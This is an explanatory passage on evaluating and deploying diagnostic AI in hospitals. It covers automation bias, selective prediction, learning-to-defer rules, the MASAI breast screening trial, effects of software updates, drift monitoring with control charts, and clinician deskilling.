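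The AI finds fewer cancers than the pathologists in hormone-treated men, so its benign results deserve less trust in this group. Pathologists who see only the first results table might also ignore its alarms, and the second table shows why that would be a mistake. When the AI flagged cancer in these men and the pathologist did not, six of the 11 biopsies were cancer. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 79%, but even 28% is far too high to ignore.

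### Could a warning do harm?

Such a sheet seems unlikely to make clinicians distrust the AI altogether if its warnings are specific and it also lists the AI's strengths. Distrust could spread because people tend to assume that an AI's abilities in different areas rise and fall together, as Kelly, Kumar and colleagues found with trivia questions. However, the workers whom Cabrera and colleagues warned about groups of cases where the AI did poorly rated it just as trustworthy and helpful as the other workers did. Some of the pathologists trained by Cai and colleagues said that knowing about the AI's odd mistakes in advance made them less startling.

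The opposite and more worrying danger is that a clinician might take a warning about one group as a sign that the AI is safe everywhere else. On ordinary hotel reviews, which had no warnings, people with the AI were about 13 points more accurate than people without it, and people with the AI and notes were about 20 points more accurate. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but Cabrera and colleagues think the notes led people to rely on the AI more when no warning appeared. This helped because the AI was right on 95% of those reviews. In a hospital, a group may have no warning only because nobody has tested the AI on it, which is why the sheet lists grading after hormone treatment as untested.

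Clinicians may also forget what they read. Eight of the 17 pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study didn't mention the main rule afterward, despite weekly reminders, and Gu and colleagues (2024) note that onboarding is hard to fit into routine medical practice. A link to the sheet beside the AI's output would help, and for a group where the AI does very badly, hiding the output may work better than any warning. A hospital can also test the sheet by first giving it to a random half of its pathologists. It could then compare how often each half follows the AI when it is right and when it is wrong, including on groups the sheet doesn't cover.

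## Deciding who reads which case

A fact sheet leaves each clinician to decide what to do with the AI's answer. A hospital can also build its findings into the workflow. It can show the AI's advice on every case, show it only where it is reliable, or assign each case to either the AI or the clinician.

### Advice on every case

Showing the AI's answer every time works well if clinicians combine it correctly with what they already know. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of chest conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, and the reference standard was the averaged judgment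 of five chest specialists. Yu and colleagues used data from this experiment to study which radiologists benefit from AI.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the radiologists' answers with the AI's reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone. Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

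The average hides benefits and harms that canceled out. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fit a model of how radiologists update their estimates:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8 (10 to the power 0.26). Giving the AI too little weight loses some of the benefit of good advice, but it cannot explain why advice did harm, because a radiologist who adjusts their estimate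 too little still adjusts it in the right direction.

The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's answer as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. On its own, that is a reason to suspect the condition, but if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow for which the AI usually gives 60%, it is a reason to be less worried. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap becomes more worried instead. This mistake would push the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the assessments, and in those the AI's advice increased the average error by 0.042 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, where the mistake would make the update too small or about right, the advice reduced the error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, it increased the error by 0.032. Weighted by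 their shares, these effects nearly cancel, leaving a net increase of 0.002 (0.009 − 0.024 + 0.017).

Other research suggests that the problem extends beyond this AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the tasks were not medical, but two medical trials fit the pattern. The prostate MRI readers in the study by Twilt and colleagues improved with AI but still scored below it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

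Showing clinicians the AI's advice on every case is therefore easiest to justify where they are at least as good as the AI, or where they can check a disputed answer. For example, a pathologist who disagrees with the AI can order immunohistochemistry (IHC) instead of having to weigh their own probability against the AI's.

### Advice only where it is reliable

A hospital can hide an AI's advice on cases where the advice does harm, which computer scientists call selective prediction. Researchers usually study it using past answers from clinicians working alone, and assume that clinicians would answer the same way after the AI declined to give an opinion. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

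In the study, 259 US clinicians were asked to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the software replaced every wrong prediction, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the predictions that this mechanism would withhold.

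| Treatment decisions | No AI | AI's prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians still left more patients untreated than they had without AI, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. They always read the cases without AI first, so tiredness or case order could explain some of that increase, though neither would readily explain why only one kind of error rose. The test also favored selective prediction, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Real software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

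Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians assumed it had found nothing. The conditions it did make predictions for may also have come to mind more easily as explanations for the patient's illness. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction was not evidence either way, so an instruction alone may not prevent this.

With some programs, it is sensible to treat no output as a negative result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 biopsies contain cancer, and a program displays only alarms, on 240 of the cancers and 20 benign biopsies. Of the 740 biopsies without an alarm, 60 (8%) contain cancer, so the lack of an alarm is reassuring. A second program raises the same alarms but also displays a benign result on 590 biopsies, 10 of them cancers, and withholds its answer on the other 150. Fifty of those 150 (33%) contain cancer, slightly more than the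 average for all biopsies. A pathologist who had learned from the first program to treat no output as negative would badly underestimate the risk of cancer in those 150.

Clinicians who had used decision support software before seemed less affected by selective prediction. Their rate of missed treatment was 2 points higher with it than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for clinicians who had never used such software. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience may not be the reason.

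Showing some predictions for a patient and hiding others may be especially confusing. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, participants saw either all of the AI's predictions or none, and deferring did reduce the harm from wrong AI output. A laboratory that distrusts its AI on hormone-treated men could therefore hide all the output on their biopsies, including the grade and the tumor overlay. It could also show a fact in its place, such as "one in three of these biopsies contains cancer", and check whether pathologists then miss fewer cancers.

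### Assigning each case to one reader

Deferral is a rule that sends each case to the AI or to the clinician, whichever is expected to do better. The rule follows from the prices of the two errors. As before, M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Let T be the cost of the clinician's time. For cases with the same known features, the expected costs are:

AI: P(AI misses disease) × M + P(AI raises a false alarm) × F

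Clinician: P(clinician misses disease) × M + P(clinician raises a false alarm) × F + T

The total cost is the sum of the costs of all cases, so assigning each case to the reader with the lower cost gives the lowest total. If clinicians have time for only some of the cases that the rule assigns to them, they should first take those where the AI's cost exceeds theirs by the most.

The AI's own score is often the most useful known feature. Suppose the AI would call a biopsy benign but gives it a probability q of cancer, and this probability is accurate. Leaving the case to the AI has an expected cost of q × M. The clinician should read it if the cancers caught are worth more than the extra false alarms and the time:

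q × sensitivity × M > (1 − q) × (1 − specificity) × F + T

Suppose a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, a reading is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, and the pathologist's sensitivity and specificity on such biopsies are 60% and 97%. At q = 2%, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.13 (in units of F), so the pathologist should read the biopsy. At q = 0.5%, the left side is only 0.06, so the AI's answer can be accepted without a reading. The break-even point is about 1.1%. The sensitivity in this formula must be measured on biopsies that the AI scored low. A pathologist who finds 94% of all cancers may find far fewer of those, because some cancers are hard for both the pathologist and the AI to detect.

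Agarwal and colleagues applied such a rule to airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and inferred from the radiologists' own decisions that a false alarm was half as bad as a miss. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss costs so much that the radiologist's time hardly matters, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer. Compared with radiologists working alone, this arrangement would reduce errors and still save $4.90 of the $10. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the rule would have sent far more cases to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer.

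The radiology society RSNA (2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's researchers, and the physician Eric Topol now call for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists. The calculation only partly supports their proposal because it covers one condition at a time, and a radiologist who must still check the X-ray for other conditions saves little time by skipping one. The AI was also a 2019 model, and a better one would change how cases are assigned.

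Assigning a case to one reader also discards the other's answer. In the previous section's invented fact sheet, 800 of the 1,300 biopsies from men without earlier hormone treatment contained cancer. The AI alone would miss 24 cancers and the pathologist alone 48. If both read every biopsy and the laboratory stained the 98 on which they disagreed, they would miss only the six cancers that both called benign, assuming the stain always gives the right answer. Deferral saves the pathologist's time, but two independent readings are more accurate when a good tiebreaker exists.

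### How software learns the rule

Learning-to-defer systems estimate these costs from past cases. Each training case needs the true diagnosis and the answer a clinician gave without AI. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a neural network one extra output. Besides "benign" and "cancer", it can answer "defer". For each case, the training penalty is:

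−log(output for the true diagnosis) − log(output for "defer"), with the second term counted only if the clinician was right

The three outputs must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Suppose that among similar cases 60% are cancer, 40% are benign and the clinician is right 80% of the time. The average penalty is lowest when the outputs are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.8, which gives 33% for "cancer", 22% for "benign" and 44% for "defer". "Defer" is the largest, so the case goes to the clinician. In general, the network defers whenever the clinician is more likely to be right than the AI, whose chance of being right is the probability of the likelier diagnosis. This version treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a hospital would need to add weights for the two errors.

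Few hospitals have the thousands of unaided readings with verified diagnoses that a network needs to learn from whole images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that needs less data. It works with an AI the hospital already has and does not use the images. It uses the AI's score, the clinician's answer and the true diagnosis from each past case to estimate the range of scores in which the clinicians did better than the AI. New cases in that range go to a clinician, and the AI decides the rest.

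On past cases from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two human readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AIs. These results come from simulations, which assume that clinicians would read a deferred case as they had read it originally. Jabbour and colleagues found that assumption doubtful. The AI's score also cannot reveal every weakness. For example, if the AI is confidently wrong about hormone-treated men, their biopsies will not be deferred to a clinician unless the hospital sets a separate rule for that group.

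Newer methods try to use fewer human answers. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, estimate a clinician's missing answers from the ones available, so not every clinician has to read every training case. Their method can also limit how many cases each person receives. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an expert's record statistically, which lets the system defer to someone who took no part in the training. Both teams tested their methods on image collections, so it is unknown how much labeling the methods would save in a working hospital.

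Whether the AI or the clinician should read a case can depend on which clinician is available. If the AI is right on 85% of a certain kind of case and the average clinician on 88%, the rule will defer to the clinician. This lowers accuracy when the case goes to a clinician who is right on only 80%. A new hospital also has different scanners and patients, which can shift the AI's scores. CoDoC has an advantage here because a hospital can refit its range of scores without retraining the AI, but the hospital still needs verified local cases.

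Deferral can also change the clinician's accuracy. A pathologist who receives only the cases that the AI found difficult will see cancer more often and have no easy biopsies for comparison. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) notes that work on deferral typically treats human accuracy and effort as fixed. A hospital should therefore try the deferral rule on live cases, with a second reader as a safeguard, before trusting the estimated gain.

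### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening, though the design tested there was more cautious. European programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI score determined whether a mammogram needed a second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. On examinations scored 8 or higher, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but only at the end of their own reading. They were told to recall women the software ranked in the top 1% unless the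 alarm was obviously false.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen, either before the next visit or within two years of the last visit. The totals for these cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

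| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of a more aggressive subtype (non-luminal A) | 43 | 59 |
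| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). The trial mainly tested whether the lighter workload would lead to more missed cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This range rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. There were fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers with AI, which is encouraging, but the researchers report these counts only as descriptive results.

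Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterward. The next screening would probably have found some of the others. Some might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. They also included 23 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of these were high-grade. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

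The in situ cancers also show how follow-up can hide misses. If the interval cancers that weren't invasive were in situ, there were seven with AI and four without. On that assumption, sensitivity for in situ cancer was 91% (68 of 75) with AI and 92% (45 of 49) without, even though AI-supported screening found about 50% more of these cancers. In situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so most of those the radiologists missed would not have been noticed within two years.

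Gommers and colleagues report that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). This group is small, so the estimate of its gain is less certain than the overall estimate. Hall notes that the trial used one make of mammography machine, one AI and one round of screening, and had no data on race or ethnicity.

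MASAI combined triage with advice, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The workload fell because most mammograms were read only once, while the AI's scores and marks probably explain much of the extra detection. The trial also didn't compare the AI with a radiologist on each kind of case, which a deferral rule requires. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that kept the readers more independent of the AI. Two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it. This design found more cancers than double reading alone, but it adds work.

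England began a larger trial of AI in breast screening, called EDITH, in November 2026. It is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its size should allow more precise results for small groups of women.

A pathology department cannot match MASAI's savings if only one pathologist reads each biopsy. It could use the same idea to decide which biopsies to send to a second pathologist, such as those where the AI's grade is close to the line between Grade Groups 2 and 3.

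### Responsibility, context and fairness

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram and remained responsible for the decision. Full deferral to AI removes that reader, which is possible for some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. In a trial with 900 people, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. For most diagnoses, however, a clinician still signs the report, and a clinician who signs without reading the case is answerable for errors they had no chance to catch.

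Asking the clinician to check the AI's answers helps only if the checking is thorough. In the model of Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, a worker can do a task, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If the worker would be right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, then handing the task over and catching a share c of the AI's errors gives a success rate of:

0.65 + 0.35 × c × 0.75

Checking the AI's answers is better than doing the task by hand only if the worker catches more than 38% of the errors. A worker who bears the effort of checking but not the full consequences of a mistake may reasonably check less than this requires, without any bias or misplaced trust. The model also predicts that a small drop in a worker's checking ability can lead them to stop checking altogether. It may overstate the benefit of checking, because it assumes that checking never turns a correct AI answer into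 a wrong one. A hospital that relies on checking should therefore allow time for it and measure how many of the AI's errors clinicians catch. If they catch few, the hospital should either have the clinician read the case first or state openly that it is responsible for the AI's result.

When the AI reads alone, the patient also loses the benefit of what the clinician would have known. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved radiologists' estimates. They give the example of a cloudy area on an X-ray, which suggests pneumonia if the patient has a cough and makes cancer more likely if not. In MASAI, radiologists could recall a woman because of symptoms she had reported, even if her mammogram looked normal. A deferral rule that uses only the AI's score would miss those symptoms. The hospital can reduce this loss by sending a case to a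 clinician whenever the request form mentions certain symptoms or treatments, or when the referring doctor asks for a clinician to read it.

Giving every patient the same reader can be worse than sending subgroups to different readers, even if it looks fairer. If the AI misses twice as many cancers as the pathologist in hormone-treated men, having it read every case would cause avoidable misses in this group. The more serious risk comes from T, the cost of the clinician's time. The rule weighs T against errors, so it can give one group a slightly less accurate reader to save money. Suppose the pathologist finds 94% of cancers in older men and the AI finds 92%, with equal specificity. The rule might still choose the AI for them, which would save time for the whole department but miss more cancers in older men. A hospital can prevent this by requiring that no group's expected misses rise above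 their present level.

Small groups need a further safeguard because a few chance results could decide who reads their cases. Keeping the existing reader until there is enough evidence is a reasonable default, but if the AI is better for a group, that group's patients will be the last to benefit. The hospital can shorten the wait by verifying more of their cases.

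## Keeping the comparison current

A hospital learns where its AI is stronger by comparing one version of the software with one group of clinicians on cases from one period. The finding can go out of date if any of these changes. A software update is the easiest change to notice because it happens on a known date, while a gradual loss of skill among clinicians is the hardest.

### When the AI changes

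An update can make an AI more accurate and still lead to worse decisions if the new errors fall where clinicians have learned to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to suspect the change.

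They measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old version reads 930 of 1,000 biopsies correctly, the new one reads 950 correctly, and both are right on 910. The score is 910/930, or 98%. The update corrects 40 errors and introduces 20, which you can't calculate from the two accuracy figures alone.

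In one experiment, online workers judged 150 objects with an AI's advice. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, or could have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some workers. They earned more if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced errors on new kinds of object, they earned less than workers whose AI had stayed at 80%.

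The payments help explain this result. A worker who always knew when to trust the AI would have earned only 15 cents more from the better version over the remaining 75 objects, so accepting a single new error would have wiped out the gain. With milder penalties, or more time to relearn where the AI fails, the same update could have helped. Missed cancers can do serious harm and pathologists get little feedback, so the conditions for using a biopsy AI are probably closer to those in the experiment.

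Bansal and colleagues also trained pairs of models on real data, the first on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. For predicting deaths in hospital, the second logistic regression model had a higher AUC (0.77 against 0.68) but kept only 40% of the first's correct answers, so a better AUC doesn't guarantee compatibility. In a pair of neural networks trained for the same task, the second kept 76%. The 40% figure is extreme, because with that overlap the new model could be right more often than the old one only if the old one was right on less than about 63% of patients. Updates to a commercial product should usually overlap much more.

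Developers can reduce new errors by changing how they train the update:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

With λ = 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice. Raising λ made the updates more compatible with little loss of performance at first, but pushing compatibility close to 100% made the new model noticeably worse. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, partly because it copied the old model's mistakes.

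A hospital can't retrain a vendor's product, but before switching to a new version it can run the old and new versions on the same archived slides and verify the diagnosis wherever their results differ. If the new errors cluster in one task or subgroup, pathologists need to know before the new version goes live.

Regulators increasingly approve updates in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to FDA, describing the intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that the first assessment covered don't need a new one. A change control plan can't account for what one hospital's pathologists have learned to expect from the AI. Drawing on the experience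 of Geneva University Hospitals, Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) note in *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* that even approved products need local checks before clinical use. They recommend repeating validation in proportion to the size of a change.

### When the cases change

A new scanner, a different stain or a new group of referring doctors can alter the comparison without any change to the software. So can a change in the mix of patients. In the first section's invented hospital, the AI led by three percentage points among untreated men and trailed by ten among hormone-treated men, who were a tenth of the total. If the hormone-treated share rose above 23%, the pathologist would be better overall, even though both performed as before within each group. Results for each subgroup therefore stay useful longer than an overall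 score.

New equipment can change the AI's results within a subgroup too. Janowczyk and colleagues treat a new scanner model as a major change. In mammography, a single threshold flagged very different shares of cases on different machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a threshold for each machine cut the number of flagged cases by nearly a third.

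Kelly and colleagues documented such a shift when they ran their mammography AI on new patients at two English screening services. They had chosen the thresholds from historical data, but in about the first two weeks the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, well above target. The human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team adjusted the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI still ranked women well, with the same AUC as in the historical data (0.98), but the old thresholds no longer suited its scores.

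Some failures are simpler. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms it developed. Two stopped running because images no longer reached them, one after someone changed the text label that scanners attach to a series of images, and the other after the hospital changed its technical systems. The team noticed when the weekly number of runs fell to zero. Its software also sends an alert when images arrive from an unfamiliar scanner model.

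Gradual changes are harder to see, and a control chart helps to separate them from chance. It plots a rate over time between two limits:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual rate and n is the number of cases in each period. If a department reads 250 biopsies a month, and the AI and the pathologist usually disagree on 8% of them, the limits are about 3% and 13%. A month would fall outside these limits by chance about three times in 1,000. But the chart is slow to detect small changes. If the disagreement rate rose to 11%, each month would have about a 16% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the chart would take about six months on average to signal the change.

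A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart reacts faster to a small, lasting change because it adds up the excess from month to month. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites earlier work that used such charts to monitor medical AI. The department expects 20 disagreements a month, so it might subtract 24 from each month's count, keep a running total that never falls below zero, and investigate if the total passes 12. Counts of 27, 29, 26 and 30 would all be within the ordinary limits, but the running total would go from 3 to 8, 10 and 16, so the department would investigate in the fourth month.

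The disagreement rate can stay steady even when both readers miss more cancers. The invented counts below show 1,000 biopsies before and after a change, such as a fading stain, that makes some cancers harder for both readers to see.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 910 | 870 |
| Only the AI right | 55 | 55 |
| Only the pathologist right | 25 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
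| AI's accuracy | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| Pathologist's accuracy | 93.5% | 89.5% |

Both readers have become four percentage points less accurate, but they agree exactly as often as before. The department would discover the problem only by checking cases on which they agree. If it verified 87 randomly chosen agreements a year, it would expect to find about one shared error before the change and about five after it.

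The department should therefore chart three rates: how often the pathologist and the AI disagree, how often the AI is right when they do, and how often both are wrong when they agree. These rates must use the answer the pathologist gave before seeing the AI's output. In a concurrent read, agreement can rise just because pathologists have started to follow the AI.

### When the clinician changes

Clinicians who use an AI every day may get worse at working without it, an effect researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. In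 the three months before the centers introduced the software, the doctors found at least one in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, when they used AI for some patients but not others, the rate in 648 examinations without AI was 22.4%.

The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but others remain. The researchers adjusted for several differences between the patients in the two periods, but Zhou notes that they may have missed some. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were selected at random. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. Sánchez adds that three months of data on either side cannot rule out seasonal variation.

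Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue in a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also pointed out that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

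A later Norwegian trial did not find lasting harm. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
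|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group's rate of finding polyps differed significantly before and after AI use. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterward were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a moderate loss is still possible. The Polish study measured unaided work while doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish study is more relevant to a hospital that keeps using its AI.

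Beginners may even learn from an AI. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. All of them heard a lecture on lung cancer, attended a short workshop on 10 real cases and then classified 30 CT scans as benign or malignant. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly decided who had AI help in the workshop and who had it in the test. The AI marked the suspicious spot and gave a probability of cancer and several measurements. On its own, it classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

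| AI help in the workshop? | AI help in the test? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Trainees who had seen the AI's output only in the workshop did 3.2 points better when working without it than those who had never seen it. In the second experiment, one group had AI help on the first 15 scans and none on the last 15. They were right on 87.7% of the last 15, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had worked unaided throughout.

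These gains have some drawbacks. In the first experiment, trainees who had AI help only in the test raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers, with sensitivity falling from about 79% to 71%. AI help in the workshop alone also seemed to make trainees' remaining mistakes more alike, which makes a second opinion less useful when it comes from a colleague who learned from the same software. When He et al. combined these trainees' answers into three-person majority votes, accuracy was 6.4 points lower than it would have been if their errors were unrelated, compared with 5.1 points lower for trainees without AI.

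The experiments tested beginners over a short period, so they don't show whether the gains last or whether an expert would benefit. The trainees also had to diagnose every scan themselves, and the best performers won a prize. Someone who hands the case over to the AI doesn't get the practice of comparing their own answer with the AI's.

### How a finding can make itself true

If a hospital finds that its AI is better than its pathologists at one task and gives the AI those cases, the pathologists will get less practice. They may then do worse when the hospital tests again, and the AI's larger lead will seem to confirm the original decision.

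Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe this feedback mathematically. Let s be a person's skill, a the AI's skill (both from 0 to 1) and d the share of tasks the person hands to the AI. Skill and delegation then change over time as follows:

change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − Δ × d × s]

change in d = κ × d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, practice improves skill and delegation reduces it at a rate set by Δ. In the second, people delegate more whenever the AI's expected error is smaller than their own, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

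If the amount of delegation is fixed, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. If people adjust how much they delegate, almost everyone ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation, and a small difference at the start can decide which. For example, when Δ = 2 and a person and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5, the person keeps their skill only if they delegate less than a third of tasks at the start. If both start at 0.8, the limit falls to a ninth. A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely for anyone, because independent work takes longer to look worthwhile.

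Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data on real people. It assumes feedback on every task, which pathologists lack, and skill in its low-skill state is zero, though a pathologist is unlikely to lose all skill. In a version where people learn from the AI's answers while delegating, skill in that state is above zero but still below the AI's. The model's useful prediction is that short-term results with the AI can look good while a person's own skill is falling.

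To detect the loss, a hospital has to compare its clinicians with their own past results as well as with the AI. Suppose the AI was right on 92% of a set of archived biopsies and the pathologists on 90%. Two years later, the same AI still scores 92% on a similar set, but the pathologists score 84%. The AI's lead has grown from two points to eight because the pathologists' accuracy fell. The hospital could reasonably respond by giving pathologists more practice, even though the larger lead seems to favor giving the AI more cases.

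### When to test again

A fixed yearly test would miss an update released the week after it, so a hospital needs triggers as well as dates.

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| New AI version or threshold | Run the old and new settings on the same archived cases before switching |
| New scanner or stain | Prepare or scan the same tissue both ways, compare the AI's answers and check the threshold |
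| New source of referrals | Recalculate the overall results and test any subgroup that the first comparison lacked |
| Alarm on a control chart | Look for a technical fault, then a change in patients, then verify extra cases |
| A year of routine AI use | Have clinicians read a set of cases without AI and compare the results with their earlier ones |
| No other trigger for a year | Review the charts, the audited cases and clinicians' complaints |

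Mayo Clinic already requires a yearly review of each algorithm. The other intervals are judgments, because no study has established how quickly diagnostic skill fades.

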